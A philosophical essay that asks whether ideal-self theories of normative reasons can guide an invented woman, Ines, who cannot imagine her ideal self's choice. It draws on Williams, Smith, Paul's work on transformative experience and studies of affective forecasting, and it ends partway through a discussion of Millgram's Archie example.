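# Can idealised deliberation settle what a person has reason to do when she cannot imagine her ideal self's choice?

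## What is the ideal-self test of a reason?

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. If a bridge is down, that fact counts in favour of taking another road, even for a driver who has not heard about it. A motivating reason explains why somebody did what she did. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Michael Smith (2004) gives the example of a cat that meows at the door in the morning. Hunger and a wish for food explain the meowing, so the cat has a motivating reason, but Smith thinks a cat is too simple a creature to have a normative one. People often have one kind of reason without the other. Someone can do a thing she has no normative reason to do, or fail to do a thing she has every normative reason to do.

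Many philosophers hold that a person's normative reasons depend on what she would want, or advise herself to do, if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them without mistakes. This improved version of her is her ideal self, and we apply the ideal-self test by asking what her ideal self would want. People use an everyday version of the test when they say "you wouldn't want that if you knew what it was like", which is often good advice when the missing fact is small. The test is harder to apply when the person cannot imagine what her ideal self would choose.

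Ines, an invented example, has cared for relatives all her life, and a university far from home has now offered her a place. She has never lived without someone depending on her. She can believe that an ideal version of herself, who knew exactly what both lives would be like, would make a choice, but she has no idea what it would be. How serious a problem this is for the ideal-self test depends on how the test is defined, and philosophers have stated it in several ways that are not equivalent.

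### Why actual desires are a poor guide

The simplest theory of reasons needs no ideal self. It holds that a person has a reason to do something if doing it would serve one of her desires. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, the source of most of the later debate, calls this the "sub-Humean model", because people credit it to David Hume, whose own view was more complicated. Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. He asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

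Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink; it is more natural to say that he thinks he has one and is wrong. But if he drinks, his desire and belief explain his action just as they would have if the bottle had held gin. Since people sometimes act for reasons, a theory of reasons should keep some link with such explanations. Williams still decides that the man has no reason to drink, because saying otherwise would make claims about reasons concern only explanation and ignore whether he would be acting rationally on the facts.

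The case yields the rule that a desire gives a person no reason to act if it rests on a false belief, or if she falsely believes that the act would satisfy it. Either condition can apply to the petrol drinker, depending on how we describe his desire. His desire to drink what is in this bottle rests on the false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin does not rest on a false belief, but drinking from this bottle will not satisfy it.

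It follows that people can believe they have reasons that they do not have, and can have reasons that they know nothing about. Williams holds that an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if its relevance is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew the fact. Williams does not try to say where the line falls. This hardly matters for the petrol drinker, since the unknown fact is what the glass contains, but it matters a good deal for Ines, because the facts that bear on her choice concern what several years of study would be like and how they would affect her.

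Williams also uses "desire" broadly. A person's motivational set contains her ordinary desires along with her projects, loyalties, habits of emotional response and dispositions to value things. Its contents need not be selfish, and deliberation can add to them or remove some. Deliberating can mean finding the means to an end, working out how to fit two aims together by pursuing one before the other, deciding which of two conflicting aims weighs more, or settling what would make an evening entertaining, given that one wants entertainment. It also includes imagining how things would be, and Williams deliberately leaves it vague where such thinking stops. A sound deliberative route is a course of correct reasoning and imagining that leads from the motivational set to an act.

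An internal reason depends in this way on the person's motivational set, while an external reason would hold whatever the set contained. Williams gives the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation could lead him from what he cares about to joining up, he has no internal reason to join. If his family still insist that he has a reason, they must mean an external one.

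Williams thinks that there are no external reasons. Suppose that Owen came to believe that family honour gave him a reason to enlist, and so acquired a new motivation. For the family's claim to have been true all along, he would have to acquire that motivation by thinking correctly, not just by being moved by a stirring speech. But Williams argues that Owen can reason only from motives he already has, so any reason he reached this way would be internal. Williams allows that people who seem to be claiming an external reason are often making a hopeful claim about an internal one. When we tell a man who professes no interest in his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

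Many philosophers reject the conclusion. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) is close to Ines's situation. Someone will travel to Israel in six months and will regret not studying Hebrew if she knows none by then. According to the objection, she has a reason to study now, even if she does not currently care about Hebrew or her future regrets. A defender of internal reasons must either find something in her present motivational set that the lessons would serve or deny that she has the reason.

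### From a person's good to her reasons

The idea of consulting an improved self is older than this dispute and began as a theory of a person's good rather than of her reasons. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick proposed that a man's future good is what he would now want if he could foresee and fully imagine the results of every course open to him. John Rawls applied this proposal to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that the good plan for a person is the one she would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts. In 1979, Richard Brandt described the correction of desires as a kind of "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person exposes her desires to vivid and repeated information and sees which survive.

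*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reconstructs how the test was refined, with each version fixing a problem in the one before. In the simplest version, a thing is good for me if I desire it. But then a strong drug is good for me if I desire it because I haven't heard about its long-term effects. In the next version, a thing is good for me if I would desire it with full information about it. Information is useless to someone who can't understand it, so the ideal self must also be able to understand it. Some of what matters can't be learned from a description. To know which of two films to see, I need to know how each would affect me, and only someone who has watched them knows that. The ideal self must therefore have experienced all the lives open to me.

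Shemmer uses an example to show the problem with such a heavily idealised self. An uneducated labourer's ideal self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving hard theorems, so it naturally wants to prove another. We can infer very little from that desire about what would be good for the labourer.

Peter Railton's 1986 formula addresses the problem by changing what the ideal self has desires about. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003) quotes it alongside Sidgwick's. On Railton's account, a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The mathematician now only has to look at the labourer's life and want something for him, which need not be theorems.

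Smith carried this structure over to reasons in the 1990s. Smith reads Williams as holding, in effect, that a person's desires, corrected by principles of reason, settle what she has normative reason to do. But Williams allowed that two people might correct their desires this way and still want different things. Smith argues that this would make reasons too arbitrary to justify anything, and that when we speak of reasons we assume that all ideal selves would want the same things. Overton (1996), reviewing a 1995 paper in which Smith argued this against Williams, saw no obvious ground for the claim, since putting one's desires in order could leave some purely personal ones unchanged. Smith has since developed different doubts. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, describes the original argument for the theory as a dead end and offers another, but still thinks of the ideal counterpart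 as an adviser.

Theories of a person's good and theories of her reasons use many of the same ideas and are easy to confuse, but they are about different things. Ines may have a reason to stay because an elderly relative needs her, even if staying does her no good at all. Williams allows for this by including loyalties in a person's motivational set. Arguments against one kind of theory often apply to the other. David Sobel, for instance, noticed that a fully informed self would not want more information, although information can be good for the rest of us, and then made the parallel point about reasons. But each argument needs to be checked before it is applied to the other kind of theory. Someone might defend a theory of well-being by stipulating that the ideal self cares only about the actual person's welfare. In a theory of reasons, the same stipulation would eliminate Ines's reason to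 stay for her relative's sake.

### The angry squash player

We now have three formulas. Let A be a person, C her actual circumstances, φ an act open to her in C, and A+ her ideal self.

- Williams's condition: A has a reason to φ in C *only if* some sound deliberative route leads from A's motivational set to her φ-ing.
- The example model: A has a reason to φ in C *if and only if* A+ would want to φ.
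- The advice model: A has a reason to φ in C *if and only if* A+ would want A, as she actually is, to φ in C.

Williams's condition can rule reasons out, but it cannot by itself establish that someone has one. It mentions no ideal self, only a route that starts from the person. The other two are full equivalences, but an equivalence leaves open which side explains the other. Perhaps A+ wants A to φ because there is already a reason for A to φ. Idealising subjectivism is the view that the ideal self's attitudes make it true that the person has a reason. Most of the philosophers who argue over these formulas have that stronger view in mind.

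The example model differs from the advice model in having a flaw that Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy. Smith illustrates it with a squash player, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Gary Watson. The player has just lost, cannot bear losing, and badly wants to hit the winner with his racket.

If the losing player were thinking clearly, his rage would subside and he would want to cross the court and shake the winner's hand. The example model, which derives a person's reasons from what his ideal self would want to do, therefore implies that the actual player has a reason to cross the court. But he is still angry, and if he gets within reach of the winner he may smash the racket into the man's face, so he has reason to keep away instead. His temper is what counts in favour of keeping away, and the model misses this reason because idealising him removes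 his temper.

On the example model, A has a reason to φ because she would want to φ if she were ideal. But some reasons exist only because she is not ideal. They disappear once we imagine her as ideal, so the test misses them. Anger is one example. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses a man prone to logical mistakes who could take a course in logic. His ideal self reasons perfectly and would gain nothing from it. Robertson describes someone whose ignorance gives him a reason to go to the library. Ines's case is similar, since one reason for her to go to university is how much she does not know, and the fully informed Ines already knows it.

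Sušnik uses a question from R. M. Hare to consider whether the ideal self could be put in the player's shoes, temper included. Hare asks whether your likes and dislikes are part of the shoes when I imagine myself in yours. An ideal self without the player's temper is not in the player's circumstances, but one with that temper is no longer ideal.

The advice model avoids this problem because the ideal self advises the actual self instead of taking his place. The calm player knows what the furious one is liable to do, so he wants him to stay on his own side and cool off. As Overton summarises the point, it would be foolish to copy a better self who is calm in situations that make me tense; I do better to ask him what I should do, given my hang-ups. Likewise, the ideal self would advise the man with the bad logic to take the course and the ignorant man to go to the library. This is why Smith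 adopted the model, and it plainly gives better answers than the example model in these cases.

The cases count less clearly against Williams. Robertson points out that Williams's condition requires only that a person *could* be moved by the consideration after sound deliberation, and someone who knows he is ignorant can go to the library for that reason while still ignorant. Sušnik says the squash player has a reason to congratulate the winner all along, and that his rage is an obstacle to acting on it. That may be right about congratulating the winner, but it leaves out the reason to keep away, which is the one that matters right after the match. Still, a player who could take his own rage into account might reason his way to that as well.

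### What the adviser costs

Sušnik shares Steven Arkonovich's reading of Williams, but Arkonovich goes further. He argues that accounts that appeal to an ideal adviser are themselves liable to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. In his view, they can avoid it only by accepting the idea that motivated deliberative accounts like Williams's, and the advice model is then not much different from those accounts or much better.

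An error of this kind could arise because idealisation changes the adviser, even though the advice model keeps the actual person's circumstances fixed. These changes may affect what the adviser wants for other people, including the person she used to be. Shemmer imagines that my ideal self goes through a religious conversion while becoming fully informed, and that the information permitted the conversion but did not require it. The convert would like me to follow, but doing so would be unreasonable from my standpoint. In another case, my ideal self wants leisure for himself and hard work for me. Shemmer says we should infer only that this ideal self has a perverse wish to see me suffer, not that I would be better off working hard.

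An adviser therefore needs a standard for getting from what she wants to what she should want for someone else. Shemmer shows that requiring her to be benevolent is circular in a theory of well-being, because to be benevolent is to promote somebody's well-being, which the theory is meant to define. A theory of reasons would be equally circular if it required the adviser to want the person to do what that person has reason to do. A more promising standard is the person's own motivational set, so that the adviser wants for Ines whatever best develops the things Ines cares about. Williams began with roughly this standard, which gives Arkonovich's complaint some force.

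Philosophers disagree about how far the advice model departs from the actual person. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, accepts that it is the best version of the view that all reasons are internal, but argues that it undoes the view. Something has to constrain how the adviser's desires develop, and if the constraint is a set of rational requirements that hold whatever the person now wants, her present desires have lost their special role. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the adviser is tied so closely to the actual person's psychology that the model can account only for internal reasons. Much depends on how drastic the idealisation is. An adviser who differs from me only in knowing what is in the bottle is still recognisably concerned with my affairs, but one who has lived every life open to me may not be.

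The same distance between a person's actual and ideal selves determines how well she can predict the advice. Anyone can say what the calm squash player would recommend, and the angry player could probably have said it himself that morning, because the two differ in one respect and the question concerns the next few minutes. Ines's adviser has lived through both the years at university and the years at home, in enough detail to compare them, and has presumably come to care about things Ines has never encountered. To predict the advice, Ines has to work out what such a person would value, and then what that person would want for somebody who does not value those things, or does not value them yet. The example model would have required only the first step. Smith added the second, which made the test more accurate but harder for someone in Ines's position to use.

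Ines also cannot solve the problem by consulting a less idealised version of herself. Williams remarked in a late postscript, which Sušnik quotes, that the reasons of the two selves can always differ until "the distance between the actual and the imaginary improved agent" is gone. But an adviser no different from Ines would know only what she knows, and so could not picture the university either.

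### Four questions about Ines

If Ines cannot imagine what her ideal self would choose, she could be facing any of several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. There might be an answer that she can never find out, or she might find it out and be right to ignore it. It therefore helps to ask four questions separately.

1. Is there an answer? Perhaps the facts about Ines, together with the rules for idealising her, fix a single choice. Perhaps they do not, and one fully informed Ines would go while another, no less well informed, would stay. In that case her failure to picture the choice is not ignorance, since there is nothing definite for her to be ignorant of.

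2. Can she learn it? The man with the petrol could have sniffed the bottle. If the relevant knowledge comes only from living the life in question, Ines has no equivalent of sniffing, and it is a further matter whether a reason that she cannot discover is a reason that she has.

3. Does it bind her? Suppose the advice arrived in a sealed envelope, guaranteed genuine. Ines might still wonder why the wishes of so different a woman should count for more than her own, and David Enoch has pressed a general form of this worry by asking why a theory that founds reasons on attitudes should prefer idealised attitudes to real ones.

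4. Can other people supply what her own reflection lacks? Williams mentions in passing that the persuasions of others can help someone to a more concrete sense of what a choice would involve. Ines may know somebody who left a family like hers to study, and somebody else who was offered the chance and stayed at home.

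## Why might a person be unable to imagine her ideal self's choice?

Five different things could keep Ines from working out whether her ideal self would go to university or stay at home.

She may lack facts. In *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, Arpaly mentions poor children in America who fail a course because their parents cannot afford crayons. Someone from a richer family knows that crayons cost money and that school projects need them, but may never connect the two facts. Someone who lacks hundreds of small facts like this can feel that she has no idea what the other life is like. Ines may not know that students can take a term off, or that most classes finish by three. Anyone at the university could tell her if she knew what to ask.

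Missing concepts are harder to put right. Suppose that in Ines's family everything a person does counts either as work for somebody or as rest. A student tells her that he spends his days on a problem in geometry because it interests him. She takes this to be a kind of rest, and thinks that so much of it would be hard to bear. She has heard the fact but is assessing a different life from the one he described. Decision theorists speak of "awareness growth" when someone comes to see possibilities that she had not considered at all. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) notes that some have treated life-changing experiences as a case of it.

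Description can't teach a person what some experiences are like. The philosopher David Lewis had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and thought that no lessons about it would teach him what it tasted like. Similarly, Ines has never spent a month in which nobody needed her, and a description of such a month may not teach her what it would be like.

She may also be wrong about what she wants now. Ines says she would stay because she loves her relatives. But she may be afraid of being a beginner, or like being the person everyone relies on, and these motives can be hard to tell apart. On Williams's account, deliberation starts from her actual motivational set, so if she misreads the set, she will misjudge where sound deliberation would lead. Passing states can mislead her too. Arpaly observes that hungry shoppers buy too much food, and mentions a friend who packs too little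 lunch because he packs it just after dinner.

Even without any of these gaps, Ines could have too much to work out. If the next few years hold twelve independent yes-or-no decisions, she has 4,096 possible courses to compare, before allowing for luck. *Real World Problems* (2018) distinguishes limits on what a person can know from limits on her ability to deliberate. Ines has both kinds of limit, which her ideal self by definition lacks.

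### Paul's argument about transformative experience

Most of the recent debate concerns experiences a person has never had. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what she thinks it would be like.

1. To choose rationally, a person gives each possible outcome of an act a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. This gives the act's expected value, and she picks the act with the highest. Rough figures will do.
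2. In a choice like this one, the value that concerns her is mainly what each outcome would be like for her to live through.
3. Some experiences are *epistemically transformative*: nobody can know what they are like without having them.
4. Having one's first child is such an experience.
5. Someone who does not know what an outcome would be like cannot know its value for her, even roughly, so she has no rationally acceptable value to give it.

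So she cannot carry out the procedure in the first premise, whichever way she leans. She might guess a value correctly, but Paul would call that luck.

Paul illustrates the third premise with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she first sees something red. Paul adds that Mary cannot know beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly she will react. Paul thinks a person without children is in Mary's position, because nothing she has done so far, including looking after a nephew, is enough like creating and raising a child of her own.

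Parenthood is also *personally transformative* for most people: it changes what they care about most. Paul calls an experience that is transformative in both ways a "transformative experience". Her conclusion does not depend on the change in values, but the change makes the problem more serious and adds unknowns, such as whether the new parent will care less about her career or love her partner more.

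Numbers show where the difficulty lies. Suppose that staying at home is worth 50 to Ines, and that leaving would be worth 90 if it suited her and 10 if it did not. If *p* is the chance that it would suit her, the expected value of leaving is

90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 80*p*

This is more than 50 when *p* is more than one half, so she should leave if she thinks leaving is more likely than not to suit her.

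Paul's objection is that Ines has no basis for the figures 90 and 10. If she were missing only *p*, she could use the rules decision theorists have for people who know what the outcomes are worth but have no idea how likely they are. Under the cautious "maximin" rule, she would compare the worst outcomes of each act and stay, since 50 is better than 10. Under the optimistic "maximax" rule, she would compare the best outcomes and leave, since 90 is better than 50. Neither rule uses *p*, but both use the 90 and the 10.

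Ines's decision depends heavily on the values she assigns to the outcomes. With *p* held at one half, if the good outcome is worth 60 instead of 90, the expected value of leaving is 35 and she should stay. If the good outcome is worth 90 but the bad one is worth 45, the expected value is 67.5 and she should leave. Labelling the outcomes "it suits her" and "it does not suit her" does not supply these values. Paul considers labelling the outcomes of tasting Vegemite "delicious" and "disgusting", and replies that someone who has never tasted it does not know how intense either state would be. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes the gap as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value" of having the experience.

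### Can she be uncertain about her own values?

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, replies that the value of leaving is another thing Ines is uncertain about, and decision theory is designed to handle uncertainty. She does not have to know how much she would value leaving, because she can list the values it might have for her and give each one a probability. One possibility is that leaving is worth 90 to her, and she knows what that possibility is worth because its description includes the figure.

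Pettigrew's example is a person deciding whether to adopt a child, who is certain that his application would succeed. Suppose 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. If he uses these proportions as his probabilities, the expected value is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If remaining childless counts as 0, he should not apply, even though 70% of parents are glad to be parents. Ines could calculate the same way. With a 30% chance of 90, a 40% chance of 60 and a 30% chance of 10, leaving has an expected value of 54, slightly more than staying.

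I think this is a good answer to the objection as Paul first states it, but it replaces the missing values with probabilities, and the person needs a source for those. Paul doubts that a prospective parent can reasonably narrow down either the possible values or their probabilities. In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which Pettigrew quotes, Paul also argues that someone who takes her probabilities from statistics about other people is no longer choosing from her own point of view, so the choice is not authentically hers. The 2015 paper gives the example of Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the statistics, which Paul finds bizarre.

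Relying on statistics may be bizarre, but that is a different complaint from the original one, which was that Ines could not choose rationally. Now she can, though less authentically. How much less also depends on how she uses the statistics. She could start from other people's experience and adjust for how she differs from them, rather than ignore everything she knows about herself, which would be strange.

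She may have some evidence of her own, too. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough to give a person partial knowledge, which she can use to assign probabilities. Ines has had weekends when a cousin took over. Paul would probably say that she can learn as little about a free year from a free weekend as someone can learn about parenthood from babysitting. That seems too strong for Ines, though a weekend that ends with her going back on duty could mislead her.

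Pettigrew also points out that Paul's objection applies only if decision theory governs how people deliberate. Someone might take an umbrella because Mary Poppins would, on a day when taking one happens to have the highest expected value. He chose rationally if decision theory only evaluates choices, but not if it also governs deliberation, because he never considered the rain. Paul's objection concerns what a person can work out before she chooses, so it leaves open whether leaving has a definite value for Ines. If there could be an ideal self who had lived both lives, that self might know the value, but Ines cannot work out what it would advise.

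### Choosing on other grounds

Another response is to deny that the choice must depend on what the experience would be like. Paul accepts that it sometimes need not. A tourist could rationally try Vegemite for a large cash reward, and people used to have children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm. According to Villiger, several philosophers think such considerations are often enough in modern life too. Antti Kauppinen goes furthest, arguing that such choices should rest on something objectively valuable that builds on a person's past efforts and fits her commitments. If Ines stays because an elderly relative needs her, or leaves because she has wanted to be an engineer since she was ten, she can have a good reason without knowing what either life would feel like.

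Paul answers that the unknown value might swamp everything else. Being a parent could turn out so wonderful or so dreadful that no other consideration mattered, and Villiger defends Paul on this point. But Paul also says that in high-stakes cases swamping is much more likely than not. Saying so requires an estimate of how large the unknown value will be, and on Paul's own account a person who has not had the experience cannot make one. If Paul bases the estimate on what parents report, then Ines can set her probabilities from the same kind of evidence, as Pettigrew recommends. Some reasons also do not compete with enjoyment. A person who keeps a burdensome promise need not believe that she will have a better time by keeping it.

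Paul's own solution is that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, whether it turns out well or badly. Villiger reports that few philosophers accept this. If the value of an unknown experience can swamp other values, it can presumably swamp the value of discovery too. The proposal also doesn't help someone whose options are all transformative. Ines could be in this position if staying means nursing a relative through a last illness, which she has never done.

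### Ordinary failures of imagination

Arpaly agrees that people are very bad at foreseeing what a changed life will be like, but doubts that this usually has much to do with knowledge that only experience provides. She thinks it comes mostly from two ordinary defects, our poor imaginations and our excessive trust in them.

Arpaly's example is an academic with a new baby, who says that people told him he would get no research done for the first few months, but he guesses he didn't take them seriously. He understood the information but ignored it because he could easily picture himself working while the baby slept. Arpaly calls a related error "runaway simulation". We try to understand other people by assuming that they would feel what we would feel in their place, and the assumption becomes a belief that no evidence can change. For decades, Arpaly believed that anyone who claimed to be full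 after a salad was lying or self-deceived. In a much grimmer case, people whose partners are severely depressed conclude that their partners are pretending, because they cannot imagine being so miserable without a cause.

The same thing happens when people imagine their own future selves, especially selves with different desires. Desires affect what a person notices and remembers as well as what she enjoys. Arpaly loves owls, and so has noticed that the word "knowledge" contains "owl". Someone who merely tried to imagine loving owls would probably miss it. So even if Ines could correctly list everything her ideal self would care about, she would probably miss much of what would be obvious to someone who cared about those things.

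Arpaly makes an exception for new kinds of sensation. A blind person who cannot imagine red has not overlooked anything, because she could not have worked out what red looks like from what she already knows. Mary is probably in the same position. So Arpaly can accept what Paul says about Mary and still deny that prospective parents are like her. In many cases, they failed to put together things they already knew.

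If Paul is right about Ines, she is not at fault for failing to imagine university life. Reading and asking around will not tell her what it would be like, so she would have to go to find out. If Arpaly is right, Ines can make some progress at home by collecting details and by believing what people report even when she cannot picture it. Arpaly thinks an outstanding novel can help, which Paul doubts. On Arpaly's view, the ideal self is also less mysterious, since it would differ from Ines largely in knowing more details and imagining them better.

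Arpaly's diagnosis, unlike Paul's, implies that Ines should not take much comfort if she suddenly finds she can picture her ideal self's choice vividly, because the academic could picture himself working too. Arpaly admits having little practical consolation for people who face these choices. Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, is more hopeful about everyday decisions, where imagination only has to be good enough. Most of us, for example, can imagine fairly well whether we will make it up the stairs to the seventh floor. But Vogt allows that pessimism may be more plausible for some high-stakes decisions in which people have to imagine their changed selves, and Ines faces such a decision.

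### How well do people predict their own feelings?

Psychologists have studied a narrower version of this problem for decades by asking people to predict how they will feel after an event, then asking them afterwards how they feel. These predictions are called affective forecasts, and the classic finding is that people overestimate how much events will affect them.

In experiments published in 2000, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked college football fans how happy they would be in the days after their team won or lost. The fans overestimated the effect of the result, partly because they expected to think about the game more than they did. When fans first filled in a diary of what else they would be doing that week, the error shrank but did not disappear. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) puts the errors in these experiments at between about 0.7 and 1.1 standard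 deviations, where 0.8 counts as large.

Levine and colleagues also produced the effect themselves. Two weeks before an exam, students in California predicted how happy they would be "in general" during the week after learning their grade, on a scale from 1 to 9. In the group that answered the usual question, 72 students got a lower grade than they expected. They had predicted an average happiness of 4.42 if that happened, but they reported an average of 6.36 a few days after the result.

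That is a large error, but Levine and colleagues argue that much of it comes from how researchers ask the question. A student who has just imagined a bad grade and is then asked how happy she will be "in general" may think the question is about the grade. When researchers later ask how happy she is in general, they don't mention the grade, so she answers about her life. To test this, they first asked other students how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. Among the 68 students in this group who got a lower grade than they expected, the average error fell from 1.94 points to 0.63.

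A study of the 2008 US presidential election gave similar results. Levine and colleagues analysed the answers of 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. McCain's supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted when the later question was about happiness in general, but the error was 0.05 when it was about Obama's victory. The team also pooled 84 studies. Among those that questioned people after a delay, the average error was large (0.80) for general questions and smaller (0.37) for questions about the event itself. The smaller error did not differ reliably from zero, but few studies had used that design.

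Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the pooled analysis left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. These criticisms do not apply to the exam and election experiments, which seem to me to show that the wording accounts for a good part of the error. But the experiments do not show that individuals know themselves well. In the exam study, students asked specifically about their grade were right on average, but the correlation between each student's prediction and her later feelings was only 0.31.

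Ines might correctly predict how guilty she would feel whenever she thought about her relatives, but still be quite wrong about how much of the week she would spend thinking about them.

Recent results on how well people predict their feelings are mixed. In *Be optimistic or be cautious* (2022), 42 people predicted how positive they would feel if someone accepted their offer in an allocation task. Their average prediction was 7.05 and their average report 6.35, and a second study with 96 people found a similar gap. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, found much smaller errors over short periods. They followed 209 adults in Australia for a week. Each evening the participants predicted the next day's feelings on a scale from 0 to 100, and during the day their phones prompted them up to nine times to report how they felt. Participants overestimated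 their positive feelings by only about three points. But when someone predicted a day ten points better than her usual, the day turned out less than three points better on average. Predictions for the whole week, which is still very short compared with a degree, were further off for negative feelings, averaging 39.7 against the 31.6 reported at the end.

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli 2022) uses this literature to test Paul's argument directly. If transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should be especially bad at predicting how happy they will be after them. Mathony and Messerli took the suitable studies from the 84 that Levine and colleagues had pooled and sorted them by whether the event was transformative, such as serious illness, or ordinary, such as a football game. The average error was 0.71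 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for ordinary ones. They conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken, provided that predicting happiness is a fair measure of the ability to imagine a future life.

I don't think the evidence supports so firm a conclusion. Only four of the studies concerned transformative events, while 44 concerned ordinary ones. The test's margin of error is very narrow because it counts thousands of participants, but four studies are a small sample of the ways a life can change. Mathony and Messerli also kept only studies that asked about happiness in general, the question that Levine and colleagues think people misread, so some of the error in both groups may come from the wording. And Ines could predict her happiness correctly without knowing what her ideal self would choose, since that self might care more about her relatives, or about engineering,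 than about how happy she would be. The result still counts a little against Paul's claim that transformative choices are a special case, but it offers Ines little comfort, because the predictions were about equally poor in both groups.

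## Can she have a reason that her own thinking cannot reach?

Defenders of the ideal-self test can say that Ines may have a reason she cannot work out for herself, just as a column of figures has a total even if the person holding it cannot add. They offer the test as a criterion, an account of what makes an act the right one for her to choose. It does not also have to be a decision procedure, a method she should use to choose. On this view, if her ideal self would want her to take the university place, she has a reason to take it. Her failure to imagine that self only prevents her from knowing that she has the reason.

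People already talk as if someone can have a reason that her own thinking cannot reach. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) points out that someone who learns a new fact may say that she had a reason "all along", even if nothing she knew earlier would have made the act a sensible choice. Sobel therefore separates what makes it true that a person has a reason from how she could find out about it.

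Using the theory as a decision procedure might make Ines deliberate worse. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that Williams cannot have meant people to apply his condition while they are deciding what to do. When Ines wonders whether to sit up with a sick uncle, she thinks about her uncle. If she first had to check that helping him would serve something in her motivational set, she would be thinking about herself, and Williams elsewhere criticised a similar preoccupation as "moral self-indulgence". Queloz compares the motivational set to a person's eyes, which she needs in order to see but does not herself see. In the same way, a reason can depend on Ines's motives even if she never thinks about them when she considers it.

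But the comparison with a sum has a weak point. The rules of addition fix the column's total, whoever does the adding. It is much less clear that any rules fix what Ines would want after imagining two lives well, and Williams thought they fix it only in part.

### Imagination without rules

Williams counts imagining as part of deliberating, and what a person pictures can change what she wants, but no rule determines which details she should picture or when she should stop. He concludes that there is an essential indeterminacy in what people have reason to do. According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, he has a further ground for this conclusion, that the motivational set can itself be indeterminate. The paper gives a qualified defence of this ground and argues that it would remain even if imagination did follow rules. For example, Ines may want to be useful to people,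 and nothing about her may yet settle whether designing bridges would satisfy that want.

This concession is significant, but many claims about what people have reason to do remain definite. The man with the glass of petrol has no reason to drink it, however vague the limits of imagination are. Lillehammer adds that a theory like Williams's must rule out some ways of arriving at a desire to have any definite content. Philosophers disagree about which ones. Smith's version requires a person's attitudes to form a coherent whole, but doesn't require her to imagine anything vividly. Someone might therefore remain unmoved by a consideration after deliberating as Williams recommends, but come to care about it if she deliberated as Smith recommends. Smith could call her irrational for remaining unmoved, but Williams could not.

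Smith (2012), in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, finds a problem with what Williams says about imagination. On Williams's official account, a person who deliberated correctly would desire something only if she would desire it both knowing all the relevant facts and after imagining fully and accurately what it would be like. This gives knowledge and imagination separate roles, but rationalists, who think that reason alone can require people to want certain things, can do the same. Williams is supposed to oppose rationalism, yet his account of deliberation looks just like a rationalist's.

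An example may show why the separate roles are awkward. Suppose Ines knows everything about how her uncle would manage without her, including how lonely he would be on Sundays, but it does not move her until she pictures one of those Sundays. Picturing it may have taught her another fact, in which case the requirement to know all the facts already covered it, and imagination had no separate role. Or it may only have made her respond to what she already knew. Williams would then be treating a certain response to the facts as part of deliberating correctly, which is close to what rationalists believe.

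The answer also affects what could help Ines. If she needs imagination only because it supplies facts, someone who knows the facts could tell her. But if she needs it to respond to the facts, she could hear all of them about university and still not know what she would want.

### Archie and the funeral

Williams wanted reasons to keep a link with explanations of action: if someone has a reason to do something, "it must be possible" for him to do it for that reason. Simon Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, sets out the argument that many philosophers have found in this remark:

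1. A fact gives a person a reason to act only if she could act for that reason.
2. She could act for that reason only if it could motivate her.
3. It could motivate her only if acting on it would serve some motive that she has.

It follows that a person has reason to do something only if it would serve at least one of her motives. Many philosophers who reject this conclusion still accept the first premise, which Robertson calls the Practicality Thesis. If the thesis is true, the actual Ines must be able to act for the reason, so the ideal-self test needs more than a guarantee that some improved Ines would give an answer.

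Elijah Millgram argued in 1996 that the premise is false. His character Archie can see that his life is going badly but cannot see that his own insensitivity is making it worse. Archie has a reason to stay away from people who are grieving, because he will upset them. But if he could think "I had better not go to the funeral, I'd only make things worse", he would be sensitive enough to go without upsetting anyone. So he cannot appreciate this reason, or act for it, as long as he has it.

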